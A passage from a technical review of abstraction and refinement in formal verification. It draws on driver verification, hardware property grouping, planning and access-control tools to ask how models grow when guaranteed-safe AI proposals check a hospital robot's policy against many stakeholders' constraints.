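One experiment compared a set-valued abstraction with an interval abstraction on a heating system that had to reach a target temperature within 20 steps without getting too hot or too cold. With the set-valued abstraction, the gap between the bounds fell to within 2 per cent after eight rounds of refinement. With intervals, refinement brought no improvement. This negative result applies to this way of computing intervals, and interval methods can converge for some simpler systems.

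The tool in *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) supplements the intervals with bounds on the probability of moving into larger blocks of regions. In the example of the walking person, such a bound might put the probability of moving into the nearer half between 0.4 and 0.6, which rules out the extreme case. The tool needs only a simulator and a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour changes between nearby states, so its guarantees hold with a chosen level of confidence instead of with certainty.

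A model that covers many parties can still be large even when convergence is guaranteed. In Gracia and Lahijanian's method, every region must lie entirely inside or entirely outside each area that the requirement mentions, so no region in a joint model can cross any party's boundaries. The verifier also combines the regions with a small automaton that tracks progress on the requirement. If one automaton has to track several parties' requirements, its states can multiply too.

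Finding a policy needs more detail than checking one. Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou (2026), in *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement*, explain that a verifier can merge states as long as the bound stays correct, but a policy has to pick an action in every concrete state. If two merged states need different actions, the policy gets worse. Their tool therefore keeps every concrete state. It divides the states into blocks, solves each block separately and subdivides those where the chance of success or the expected cost varies most. In a warehouse, it divides the space near crowded shelves more finely than open areas. On models with up to a million states, it was at most twice as fast as the explicit-state engine of PRISM, an established probabilistic model checker.

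### One large abstraction or several small ones

Research on planning offers a larger experiment on separate models. A planner looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a set of goals. It guides its search with estimates of the remaining cost, and if these are never too high, the search is certain to find a lowest-cost plan. A simplified model can supply such estimates because it allows every plan that the full task allows, so its lowest-cost plan costs no more than the full task's.

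In *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning*, Seipp and Helmert (2018) build simplified models of planning tasks with a refinement loop. The loop finds an optimal plan in the simplified model, tries it on the full task and adds a distinction where the plan fails. Because these models guide a search rather than prove safety, the planner can stop refining at any time. A coarse model still gives usable estimates, whereas an unfinished safety proof gives no guarantee.

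Refining one model brings diminishing returns. A conjecture by Richard Korf implies that, if every action costs 1, the highest estimate grows only with the logarithm of the number of abstract states. If raising the estimate by 1 takes twice as many states, for example, raising it by 10 takes 1,024 times as many. The conjecture rests on simplifying assumptions, but Seipp and Helmert note that experiments have repeatedly found such diminishing returns.

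Their alternative is to build several smaller abstractions, each for one goal or landmark. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. For a robot that has to deliver a package, holding the package is a landmark.

Adding up the estimates could count the same action twice. If two deliveries share a drive that costs 5, two abstractions might each include it and give a total of 10. Seipp and Helmert therefore divide each action's cost among the abstractions. They assign each abstraction only as much of the cost as is needed to keep its estimates unchanged, and pass the rest to the next.

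The approach was tested on 1,667 tasks from planning competitions, each with a limit of 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory. Refinement could take up to 15 minutes in total, however many abstractions there were.

| Abstractions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One for the whole task | 682 |
| One per goal | 744 |
| One per landmark | 749 |
| One per landmark, with less repeated work | 779 |
| One per landmark, with less repeated work, then one per goal if time remains | 790 |

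The "less repeated work" versions merge facts that a plan must achieve before it reaches a landmark, so that several abstractions don't cover the same early part of the plan.

The gain came from having the abstractions focus on different parts of the task. When Seipp and Helmert used the same refinement rule to build ten abstractions of the whole task, the planner again solved 682 tasks. With 1,000 such abstractions, it solved only 515, probably because the abstractions mostly covered the same parts of the task. Building a separate abstraction for each goal helped in 17 types of task and hurt in two. The best competing method in the comparison, which also combines many small abstractions, solved 860 tasks.

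These results support the idea that several focused models can capture more than a single general model can in the same time. But the planner still has to search the full task for a plan that achieves every goal, so the abstractions don't remove the need to consider the goals together.

### What a learned model has to predict

All these methods start with a full model and simplify it. An AI system may instead learn a model from experience, and how accurate that model must be depends on what the system will use it for. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea.

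Let *v* be a function that assigns a number to each state, such as 1 at the fire door and 0 elsewhere. For a policy *π*, one step of planning from state *s* calculates the expected value of

*r*(*s*, *A*) + *γv*(*S′*),

where *A* is the action the policy picks, *r* is the immediate reward, *S′* is the next state, and *γ* is a discount between 0 and 1 for later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models, for every state, policy and function in those sets.

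Suppose that when the robot follows its policy from a certain state, its next position is the fire door with probability 0.3, a ward with probability 0.2 and elsewhere with probability 0.5. The rewards are already known.

- If the only function is 1 at the fire door and 0 elsewhere, any model with probability 0.3 for the door qualifies, including one in which the robot never enters a ward.
- If there is also a function that is 1 in a ward and 0 elsewhere, the model needs 0.3 for the door and 0.2 for a ward, which leaves 0.5 for elsewhere, so only the true probabilities qualify.

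Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. With enough of them, only the true model remains. For a world with |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, Grimm and colleagues show that the set of qualifying transition probabilities has a dimension of at most

|*S*| × (|*S*| × |*A*| − *mk*).

The dimension is the number of values a modeller can still choose freely. *m* is the number of independent policies and *k* is the number of independent functions, meaning none of them is a weighted combination of the others. The formula comes from counting equations, because each pair of a policy and a function adds one equation per state. With 100 states, 4 actions and 4 independent policies, 10 functions give a bound of 36,000 and 100 functions give a bound of zero.

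In this example, each new independent function lowers the bound by 400, but a function that combines existing ones doesn't change it. If a third party cares only whether the robot is in a ward or at the fire door, its function is the sum of the two above, and any model that suits both officers also suits this party. As with predicates, the demands on the model depend on how much the parties' concerns overlap.

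Even one party may need the model to be accurate for several functions. To calculate the chance of reaching the fire door within ten steps, a planner repeats the one-step calculation ten times, using each result as the function for the next round.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) restates the definition of value equivalence and notes that traditional learning methods don't account for how a model will be used, so they may model irrelevant aspects of the environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that when a model's capacity is limited, the model that best fits the observed transitions may give wrong values even if another model of the same kind would give exactly the right ones.

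A value-equivalent model can be unsound, because it can leave out behaviour that the real system has. A model learned for the fire officer alone might show a robot that never enters a ward. The camera constraint would hold in that model whatever the robot did with its camera in the real hospital.

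## How industrial tools handle many rules

Organisations that routinely check many rules rarely put them all in one model. In software, they usually check rules one by one, as Apel and colleagues noted in 2016. In hardware, where one circuit can have thousands of requirements, some engineers check similar requirements in groups.

### One driver, one rule

Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier (SDV) checks whether device drivers use the Windows kernel correctly. Its first engine was SLAM, which combines predicate abstraction with the refinement loop. In *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (2006), Ball, Bounimova and colleagues describe running a version with more than 60 rules on 126 drivers. Each run checks one driver against one rule, using its own set of predicates.

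A run starts with the predicates in the rule. A rule about a lock may have just one, "the lock is held". For a driver with 100,000 lines of code, the first simplified model then has about 200,000 states, two for each line. In tests on 26 sample drivers, an average of eight predicates were in scope at each point in the program, including those that the refinement loop added.

About 30 of the 64 rules in those tests were relevant to the average driver. If no two rules shared predicates, a joint model could therefore have had up to 240 of them in scope at once.

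SDV also limits the detail within a rule. If a driver uses ten locks, the model doesn't need all 2¹⁰ combinations of held and free locks, because SDV checks the rule for each lock separately. The model of Windows around the driver also depends on the rule. A simple version calls any of the driver's routines from an arbitrary starting state. A fuller version starts the driver, adds the device, calls a routine and then removes the device. The fuller version causes fewer false alarms but takes longer, so SDV uses it only for rules that depend on earlier events such as start-up.

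The 26 drivers and 64 rules make 1,664 checks, although the published outcomes add up to four more.

| Outcome | Checks |
|---|---|
| Passed at once, because the driver's code cannot reach a violation | 885 |
| Passed after a full run | 661 |
| Violation found | 32 |
| Refinement or the tool failed | 26 |
| No result after 2,000 seconds | 64 |

Runs that finished took 101 seconds on average, with a median of 17 seconds, and needed about 30 MB of memory. The finished runs took about 20 hours in total, and the 64 timeouts took about 36 hours. But each timeout left only one rule undecided, while the joint timeouts on the Linux modules each left more than one.

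The proofs have limits of their own. SDV considers one thread at a time and assumes that the driver never uses an invalid pointer.

### From 25.7 per cent false alarms to under 4

*SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) reports that with a new engine, also called SLAM2, the false alarm rate of Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier (SDV) fell from 25.7 per cent to under 4 per cent for the older of two classes of driver. SDV still checked one rule per run, so the drop did not come from checking rules together. The rules and the model of Windows had changed as well as the engine, and a test of the old engine with the new rules helps to separate the effects.

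| | Old engine, old rules | Old engine, new rules | New engine, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4,692 | 5,727 | 5,727 |
| Checks without a useful result | 285 (6%) | 123 (2.1%) | 187 (3.3%) |
| Violations reported | 157 | 564 | 512 |
| Reported violations that were false | 31 (19.7%) | 51 (9.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |

The 25.7 per cent figure appears to be the sum of 6 per cent of checks and 19.7 per cent of reported violations, which are shares of different totals. False violations and missing results together fell from 6.7 per cent to 3.3 per cent of all checks. The old engine had already reached 3.0 per cent with the new rules.

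The new engine's main contribution was more trustworthy results. It almost eliminated false violations, although more checks ended without a result. In 64 cases, the old engine had reported a proof but the new one ran out of time or memory. Ball and colleagues have strong evidence that the old engine reached such proofs by using an unsound abstraction, a simplified model that wrongly excluded some of the driver's behaviour.

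For the newer class of driver, which has a simpler interface to the kernel, false violations fell from 75 out of 300 to 0 out of 271 with either engine. Most of that change came from better rules and a better model of Windows. Microsoft later required its own drivers to pass SDV before they shipped with Windows 7.

### 180 rules and selective detail

SDV continued to use separate runs as the number of rules grew. In *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral*, Lal and Qadeer (2014) tested a third engine, Corral, on 59 of the hardest drivers with 180 rules. This produced 5,166 checks that took a noticeable amount of time, each limited to 3,000 seconds and 2,500 MB. The checks would have taken about 15 days one after another, but because they were separate, four servers could run them in parallel, with up to 16 at a time on each server.

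Corral replaced SLAM in Windows 8.1. It left 209 checks without a useful result, compared with 430 for SLAM. However, Corral does not always give a proof, because it can stop after a set number of loop repetitions and report only that it found no bugs.

Lal and Qadeer also had to choose how precisely to model arithmetic, which affects every rule. Drivers calculate with 32-bit numbers, which behave differently from ordinary integers when they overflow or when a program manipulates individual bits. In a smaller test with 616 checks, using exact 32-bit arithmetic everywhere left 181 checks without a useful result. Using it only where an automatic analysis of the program indicated it was needed left 18, as did using ordinary integers throughout. But on the 59 drivers, ordinary integers led to at least 67 false violations, compared with seven for the selective method.

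Microsoft has since retired SDV. According to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier* page, developers can still run it from an older driver kit, but the kit for Windows 24H2 doesn't include it. Its replacement, CodeQL, treats code as a database that developers can query. In Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, the driver-kit team writes that CodeQL works on more kinds of driver project and makes new queries easier to write. None of the reasons the team gives concerns the size of SDV's models. CodeQL uses a different technology and cannot read SDV's rules directly, so the team has to port them.

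SDV has shown that separate models are workable with 180 rules and dozens of drivers. But Microsoft's teams did not compare them with a joint model in these studies, so we can't tell from SDV's record how much separate models helped or hurt speed or accuracy.

### One organisation behind the rules

SDV's rules all concern one subject, the correct use of the Windows kernel. Microsoft controlled both the rules and the kernel, so it could change a rule that caused trouble. Ball and colleagues describe more than three years of work on the 2006 rules. The team started with suggestions in the documentation, ran each rule on real drivers, and revised it when the violations turned out to be false. Kernel experts often disagreed about the finer points, and the team went back to them many times with new examples.

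Mistakes in the rules and in the model of Windows caused most of the false alarms that reached users. Of 206 violations reported in the 126 drivers, the team investigated 65 and found that 12 were false alarms.

Microsoft could even change the system that the rules described. Writing rules for the newer class of driver exposed inconsistencies in the design of its interface, which the designers then corrected. The hospital robot's three officers have no common authority comparable to Microsoft. If the fire officer and the safety officer disagree about stopping at the fire door, a verification team can't settle the disagreement by rewriting one of their constraints. SDV's success is therefore little evidence of how to reconcile constraints from independent parties.

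### Grouping hardware requirements by overlap

Chip designers face many more requirements per system. Dureja, Baumgartner and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Verification Scalability via Structural Grouping and Semantic Partitioning of Properties*, developed a way to group them at IBM and Iowa State University. The method groups requirements whose cones of influence, the parts of the circuit that can affect them, contain nearly the same variables (inputs and one-bit memory elements). Their affinity is

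1 − (variables in exactly one of the two cones) / (variables in the whole design).

Suppose a design has 20 yes-or-no variables. Requirement A depends on 12 of them, requirement B on the same 12 and one more, and requirement C on the eight that A doesn't use.

| Model for | Variables | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4,096 |
| B | 13 | 8,192 |
| C | 8 | 256 |
| A and B together | 13 | 8,192 |
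| A and C together | 20 | 1,048,576 |

A and B have an affinity of 0.95, and a model for both is no larger than the model for B alone. A and C have an affinity of 0, and a model for both has 256 times as many possible states as the model for A alone.

In large designs, the formula can give unrelated requirements a high affinity. If a design has 1,000 variables, two requirements that each depend on ten of them have an affinity of 0.98 even when they share none.

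Comparing every pair of requirements would take too long, since 11,000 requirements make about 60 million pairs. The method instead works in three stages:

1. Merge requirements whose cones contain exactly the same variables.
2. Merge requirements that depend on the same large feedback loops, if those loops contain most of the design's variables.
3. Divide each remaining list of variables into short segments, and merge requirements whose lists are similar in every segment.

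On a design with 30,628 requirements, grouping them this way took 0.42 seconds, while a standard clustering method took 2.65 hours. The standard method found fewer groups, and verification then took 0.52 hours instead of 0.76, but this saving was much smaller than the time spent clustering.

Dureja and colleagues used a strict affinity threshold of 0.9 because repeating work across groups takes less computation than enlarging a joint model, and several computers can share the repeated work.

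### What grouping gained

Dureja and colleagues tested grouped checks on 48 public designs with more than 100 requirements each. Grouping was a median of 4.3 times as fast as checking requirements one at a time, and 3.5 times as fast as checking them all together. In a further test on 24 designs, their high-overlap groups were a median of 2.5 times as fast as the same number of groups formed without regard to overlap, which were often slower than no grouping at all.

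Checking everything together was still the fastest method on five designs. One had 1,506 requirements, which took 1.45 hours to check together, 4.76 hours in groups and 18.6 hours one at a time. On these designs nearly all the requirements had the same outcome, and checking them in groups repeated work that a joint run did once.

The method also helped on nine of IBM's own designs for circuits that monitor signals inside a chip. Such designs often have more than ten million logic gates, and Dureja and colleagues call a joint check of all the requirements completely intractable. Grouping made verification 1.4 to 4.4 times as fast as separate checks. The three largest sets of requirements were:

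| Requirements | Groups | One at a time (hours) | In groups (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,506 | 53 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 9,371 | 1,027 | 52.65 | 11.89 |
| 11,035 | 1,238 | 7.94 | 2.81 |

The two largest sets still needed more than 1,000 groups, averaging about nine requirements each. IBM therefore came much closer to separate models than to a joint one.

Later results for grouping by overlap are more mixed. Guha Roy and colleagues also tried it on the ten circuits in their 2026 tests. It formed no groups on the largest. On seven of the others, the bounded search for violations went deeper on average than with separate checks, but on two it was shallower, by 13 and 44 per cent.

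### When cones overlap but proofs do not

Two requirements can depend on the same variables even though their proofs need different ones. Dureja and colleagues therefore add a second step for verifiers that use localization, which leaves out variables until a false alarm shows that the proof needs them. The verifier starts with one reduced model for the whole group and records which variables it has to restore for each requirement. When the model stops changing, the verifier uses these records to split the group and gives each subgroup a smaller model.

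This cut the time on one design from 2.04 hours to 0.65 hours. On easy problems the extra step could take more time than it saved, and one check went from 23 seconds to 37.

This second step looks more useful than the first for neural policies, because their constraints tend to have nearly identical cones. Grouping by cones would put all three of the hospital officers' constraints together, even though the fire officer's proof may never need the camera. Records of what each proof used could separate them, but a verifier has those records only after it has done part of the verification. *Scalable Verification of Designs with Multiple Properties* (Dureja and Rozier, 2019) leaves open how to predict which kind of grouping will suit a design.

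Dureja and Rozier also describe a way to avoid some checks. If one requirement implies another, a proof of the stricter one covers both. In designs of a Boeing wheel brake system with 220 requirements, their tool found such relationships in a few minutes, and the verifier then had to check less than 10 per cent of the requirements for each design. Similarly, if several parties set different speed limits for a robot, a proof that it obeys the lowest limit would cover the rest.

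### A vocabulary taken from the user's document

Amazon Web Services builds a simplified model from its customers' own words. A customer writes an access policy, which is a list of statements about who may use a resource and has nothing to do with an AI system's policy. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues (2020), in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, give an example with three statements:

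- Allow requests from network A or network B.
- Allow requests from organisation 2.
- Deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1.

A "deny" statement can cancel an "allow", so the tool has to consider these statements together to work out who has access. It can't do this by listing every possible request, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 internet addresses alone.

The tool takes its predicates from the names in the document. The network is A, B or another, and the organisation is 1, 2 or another, which gives nine combinations. The tool doesn't examine all nine, because it starts with "any request" and adds a distinction only when the current description is too broad. After six solver queries, it reports that access is open to requests from network A, to requests from organisation 2, and to requests from network B that also come from organisation 1. It never has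 to distinguish between organisations for network A.

The findings cover every request the policy allows, but they can also include some it doesn't, such as requests from organisation 2 through network B. A customer who accepts each finding separately has therefore accepted everything the policy allows. The statements must be analysed together, but the customer can still review the findings one at a time.

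The method has run in an Amazon service since December 2019. Backes and colleagues tested it on 165 of the more complicated policies in a random sample from real use. The median policy needed queries for 22 per cent of the possible findings. For 15 per cent of the policies, the tool had to query every possible finding.

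## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals say about detail in a shared model

Amazon's tool takes its predicates from a single customer's document. Researchers who propose guaranteed-safe AI want to do something harder, which is to check an AI system against requirements about the physical world written by many parties. Nobody has built such a verifier yet, so their plans describe only what they expect to need. This is weaker evidence about how much harder detail makes verification than the measurements on drivers, circuits and neural policies.

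### Who decides how detailed the model is

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single world model, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them, and they treat safety specifications the same way. Parts of a model can also differ in rigour. Engineers might describe a robot's sensors precisely and the people around it only loosely, by listing everything they could do. For models grounded in the laws of physics, they suggest building each level from the one below, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

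The same paper ranks world models from level 0, no model at all, to level 5, where a specification has to hold in every possible world. A black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a sound abstraction of physical laws is at level 4. The ranking is based on how much safety a model would provide if it worked, not on how many distinctions it makes, so a coarse model can rank above a detailed one.

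In Dalrymple's founding thesis for ARIA's programme, stakeholders deliberate over acceptable risks and specifications, while domain experts write the models with help from AI. Teams of people then audit the models, because every proof depends on them. The model has to be detailed enough to express the stakeholders' requirements, so each new requirement can raise the minimum level of detail, even though stakeholders never choose that level directly.

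### New variables and new distinctions

Suppose a night manager joins the hospital's three officers and demands that the robot never exceed 45 decibels at the bed of a sleeping patient. The full world model describes positions, speeds, the camera and the battery, but not sound or sleep. Someone has to add variables for both, with rules for how the motor's noise depends on speed, how that noise carries through a ward and when patients sleep. The simplified model then also distinguishes states by the night manager's two predicates, *loud* and *asleep*.

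Separate models help only with the distinctions. The two predicates can multiply the joint model's 36 abstract states by four, to 144, while the separate models grow from 12 states in total to 16. The new variables are necessary either way, because nobody can express the constraint without them. A separate full model for the night manager would still need variables for sound and sleep, and it would have to describe the robot's movement a second time.

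New variables are usually less of a burden for the verifier than for the people who write and audit the model. Dalrymple, who also publishes as davidad, and Owen Lynch set out this division of labour in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (2023). They write that in many applications a full model is too large to solve, but people can still compare simpler approximations against it. If any two variables might interact, experts must consider 190 pairs for 20 variables and 780 for 40. That is a lot of work, but it grows much more slowly than a joint model that doubles in size with every independent predicate.

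A new variable can also affect constraints that don't mention it. In Dalrymple's thesis, for example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. In the hospital, a loud robot might wake patients, who then walk into the corridor. If the full model already allows people in the corridor at any hour, the safety officer's proof still holds. If it rules out people there at night, it is wrong, and the verifier has to repeat the proof on a corrected model.

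Settling a conflict between parties can also add distinctions. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority. If the hospital ranks stopping for people above keeping the fire door clear, the fire officer's constraint becomes "never stopped at the fire door unless a person blocks the way". The fire officer's model then needs a predicate from the safety officer, but still none from the privacy officer.

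### A language for models from different fields

The night manager's variables also need different kinds of mathematics. Sound spreads continuously through a room, sleep is partly random, and the robot's software works in discrete steps. davidad and Lynch expect to need several kinds of model, with formal translations between them, because no single definition will cover every kind.

Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, has developing a language for this as a central aim. In his thesis, Dalrymple calls for a "meta-ontology". An ontology lists the kinds of things in the world and how they can be related. A meta-ontology is a framework for writing many such lists, just as differential equations are a framework for many models. A party with a new concern could then add concepts that the language's designers never thought of.

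*Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024), written after a workshop in March 2024, describes the language as a workbench for stakeholders, domain experts and AI assistants. Dalrymple considers existing languages for digital twins (computer models of particular real systems), such as Modelica and DTDL, inadequate because they can't express or track versions of probabilistic models of real-world systems, let alone express proofs about neural controllers.

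The language was still under development in 2026. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann explains that the programme has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and proof, because general-purpose AI improved faster than expected. The programme will start with applications in cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Program code already defines how a program's state changes, so the first demonstrations may reveal little about models that hospital staff and patients would have to share.

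Some tools for combining models already exist or are in progress. Ammann's reading list includes CatColab, the Topos Institute's collaborative environment for formal modelling. ARIA's active projects include ULTIMATE, a framework for stochastic modelling and verification led by Radu Calinescu, who also works on the care-robot rules. Another ARIA project, at Topos Research UK, is developing a mathematical theory of systems and how they combine. These projects could make a shared model easier to write, but they don't test how fast the model grows as parties join.

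Ammann also says the software should let people and AI agents work on separate branches of the stored models and proofs. When two branches conflict, the software would identify the constraint they violate. Adding a fact wouldn't require rechecking the whole database. If this works, the hospital could add sound and sleep to the full model and repeat only the proofs that depend on what changed.

### One word, several predicates

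Parties can use the same word for different things without noticing. Suppose an infection-control officer demands that a contaminated robot never be "near" a patient, meaning in the same room, while a safety officer uses "near" to mean within 2 m. If a developer treats these as one predicate and uses the safety officer's definition, a contaminated robot 5 m from a patient in the same room passes the check.

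A patient 1 m away behind a wall is near only in the safety officer's sense, so the opposite mistake is also possible. Neither definition implies the other, so a joint model needs both predicates, which splits many of its abstract states in two. With separate models, each officer can keep their own definition of "near", as long as the full model records both distances and walls.

Other words have no settled meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree about which borderline cases count as harm. A measurable substitute may work in ordinary situations but fail once an AI system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Another option is to train a neural network to recognise the concept and use its output as a predicate. But a party can't read that predicate the way it can read "speed is above 1 m/s", and any solver query that uses it has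 to include a second network.

One way to check a predicate's meaning is to show its author examples. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. For the two meanings of "near", a solver could search for a state in which exactly one holds, such as the patient being 5 m away, and the infection-control officer could decide whether that should count as near. This is much easier than proving a policy safe, because the search doesn't involve the policy.

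Ammann wants tools that reveal edge cases and hidden assumptions and help stakeholders express knowledge that they have never put into words or that is spread among them. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions that people still have to review. ARIA has funded six teams to study how specifications and verification can reflect society's values.

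Proof certificates could help parties who don't trust each other, because each party can check them independently. With separate models, the privacy officer could check the camera proof without studying anyone else's constraint. But the officer would still have to accept the full model's description of the camera and the wards, which other people may have written.

### Unchecked states or coarse groups

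A basic objection to verifying a policy in a realistic world model is that the model has too many states and actions to list. A verifier can examine them until it runs out of time or computing power, which leaves some unchecked. Or it can combine them into few enough groups to check within those limits, but then the result depends on how good the groups are, and an AI system would probably have to learn them.

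The reply is that if the simplified model is sound, a poor grouping can loosen the bound on the risk but can't produce a false proof. Suppose the robot's true chance of injuring someone during a shift is one in a million, and the hospital will accept one in 100,000. A coarse model might prove only that the chance is below one in 100. The hospital would then keep the robot out of service, which wastes a good policy but doesn't hurt anyone.

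This reply assumes that someone has proved the learned groups sound. Even then, more computing power may not make the bound tight enough. Gracia and Lahijanian showed that one common construction with probability intervals may not improve however finely the verifier divides the states. The problem is worse with many parties, because a joint model has to divide the same limited computing power among everyone's distinctions.

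Ammann accepts that physical systems with neural controllers have state spaces too large for techniques designed for hand-written programs. The programme therefore also relies on neural certificates, which are learned mathematical functions whose existence implies that a requirement holds. Checking a certificate takes far less work than finding one.

The predicate *clear*, which proved the safety officer's constraint in the braking example, can be turned into a simple certificate of this kind. With speed *v* and gap *g* as before, the certificate is the larger of

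1 − *v* and *g* − 3*v* + 1.

This number is negative in every forbidden state, and under the policy it never becomes negative if the robot starts from rest. A verifier can check this without listing combinations of predicates, and each party can have its own certificate. But the check still has to cover everything the neural policy might do.

### Whether anyone can build an adequate world model

Even a perfect proof is no use if the full model is wrong. Andrew Dickson makes this point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers. Dickson argues that proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, the guarantee for the software on the Perseverance Mars lander covered the software's internal design, but not the landing itself or even a faulty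 transistor in the computer.

Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world needs detailed data about its initial conditions. AI is likely to help with proofs, but many of the hardest problems come earlier, in modelling and specification. If solving those takes a superintelligent AI, the method will arrive too late. These points make a strong case, because a verifier can't detect an error in the model it has to assume.

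*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may be impossible to predict a temperature precisely but possible to show that it stays below 50 degrees. If the model allows for everything the real system might do, a safety proof about the model also holds for the real system, even without complete data about initial conditions.

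For example, a verifier could check whether a virus can infect people without simulating a whole body. It would model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with those on a human cell's surface, to see whether any can help the virus enter the cell. If none can, the virus is harmless. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

A model can also leave out small-scale processes. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot won some of its matches against people. The error from that simplification had no proven limit. The reply therefore adds a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when the two don't match.

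This is a good answer to Dickson for known quantities, but a weaker one for variables that nobody has included. A cautious limit on the robot's speed doesn't limit its noise if the model leaves out sound, and a monitor can't detect the omission unless something measures sound. Consulting more parties makes such omissions less likely, so the variables they add can make the model more trustworthy as well as larger.

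The cautious controller must also satisfy every party's constraints. It can't always fall back on stopping the robot, for example, because the fire officer forbids stopping at the fire door.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include uncertainty about a model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Suppose the robot acts ten times a second and *ε* is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of safety is about 99.94 per cent for one minute but only 75 per cent for an eight-hour shift. This is one reason the proposals favour proofs that cover short periods, with a backup controller ready to take over.

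Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. People might still be unable to audit such models. The researchers themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, so they prefer to allow for many possible behaviours.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the method is less suitable where outcomes depend on what particular individuals do, and rules out using it for chatbots. The method works best where the science is solid and small differences don't grow chaotically, as in electricity grids and supply chains.

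The hospital robot falls in between. Nobody can predict where a patient will walk, but the safety officer's proof needs only an upper limit on walking speed. If another party demanded that the robot never frighten a patient, the proof would have no such limit to rely on. How far guaranteed-safe AI can serve many stakeholders therefore depends on what they ask for as well as how many there are.

### Learned world models with error estimates

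If people can't write an adequate model by hand, an AI system might learn one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that keep learning a world model while a verifier checks it. The paper is a research agenda with no new experiments, but it draws on earlier work that measured the errors of learned models.

The agent would continually estimate how far its simplified model might differ from the real environment. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The learned model predicts the shortcut is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts there. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified. Current methods can't do this reliably, because many assume that the agent has explored every state or that its data will always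 come from the same situations.

Delgrange also suggests keeping every model that fits the data and accepting a new policy only if it performs better in all of them. Existing versions of this method need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

When something unexpected happens, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a new world model as a program for a probabilistic model checker. The checker would return counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise the program. Delgrange warns that the programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that errors may build up as the model or specification drifts.

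The language model could also revise the specification. With several parties, those whose constraints it changed would have to approve the new version. Otherwise, the agent might prove a requirement that nobody had agreed to.

The error estimate also has to cover the variables each party cares about. A model can predict the robot's position very well and still be wrong about noise, just as a value-equivalent model can be exact for the fire officer and useless for the privacy officer. A robot without a microphone can't learn the night manager's variables or estimate its errors about them, so people would have to supply that part of the model.
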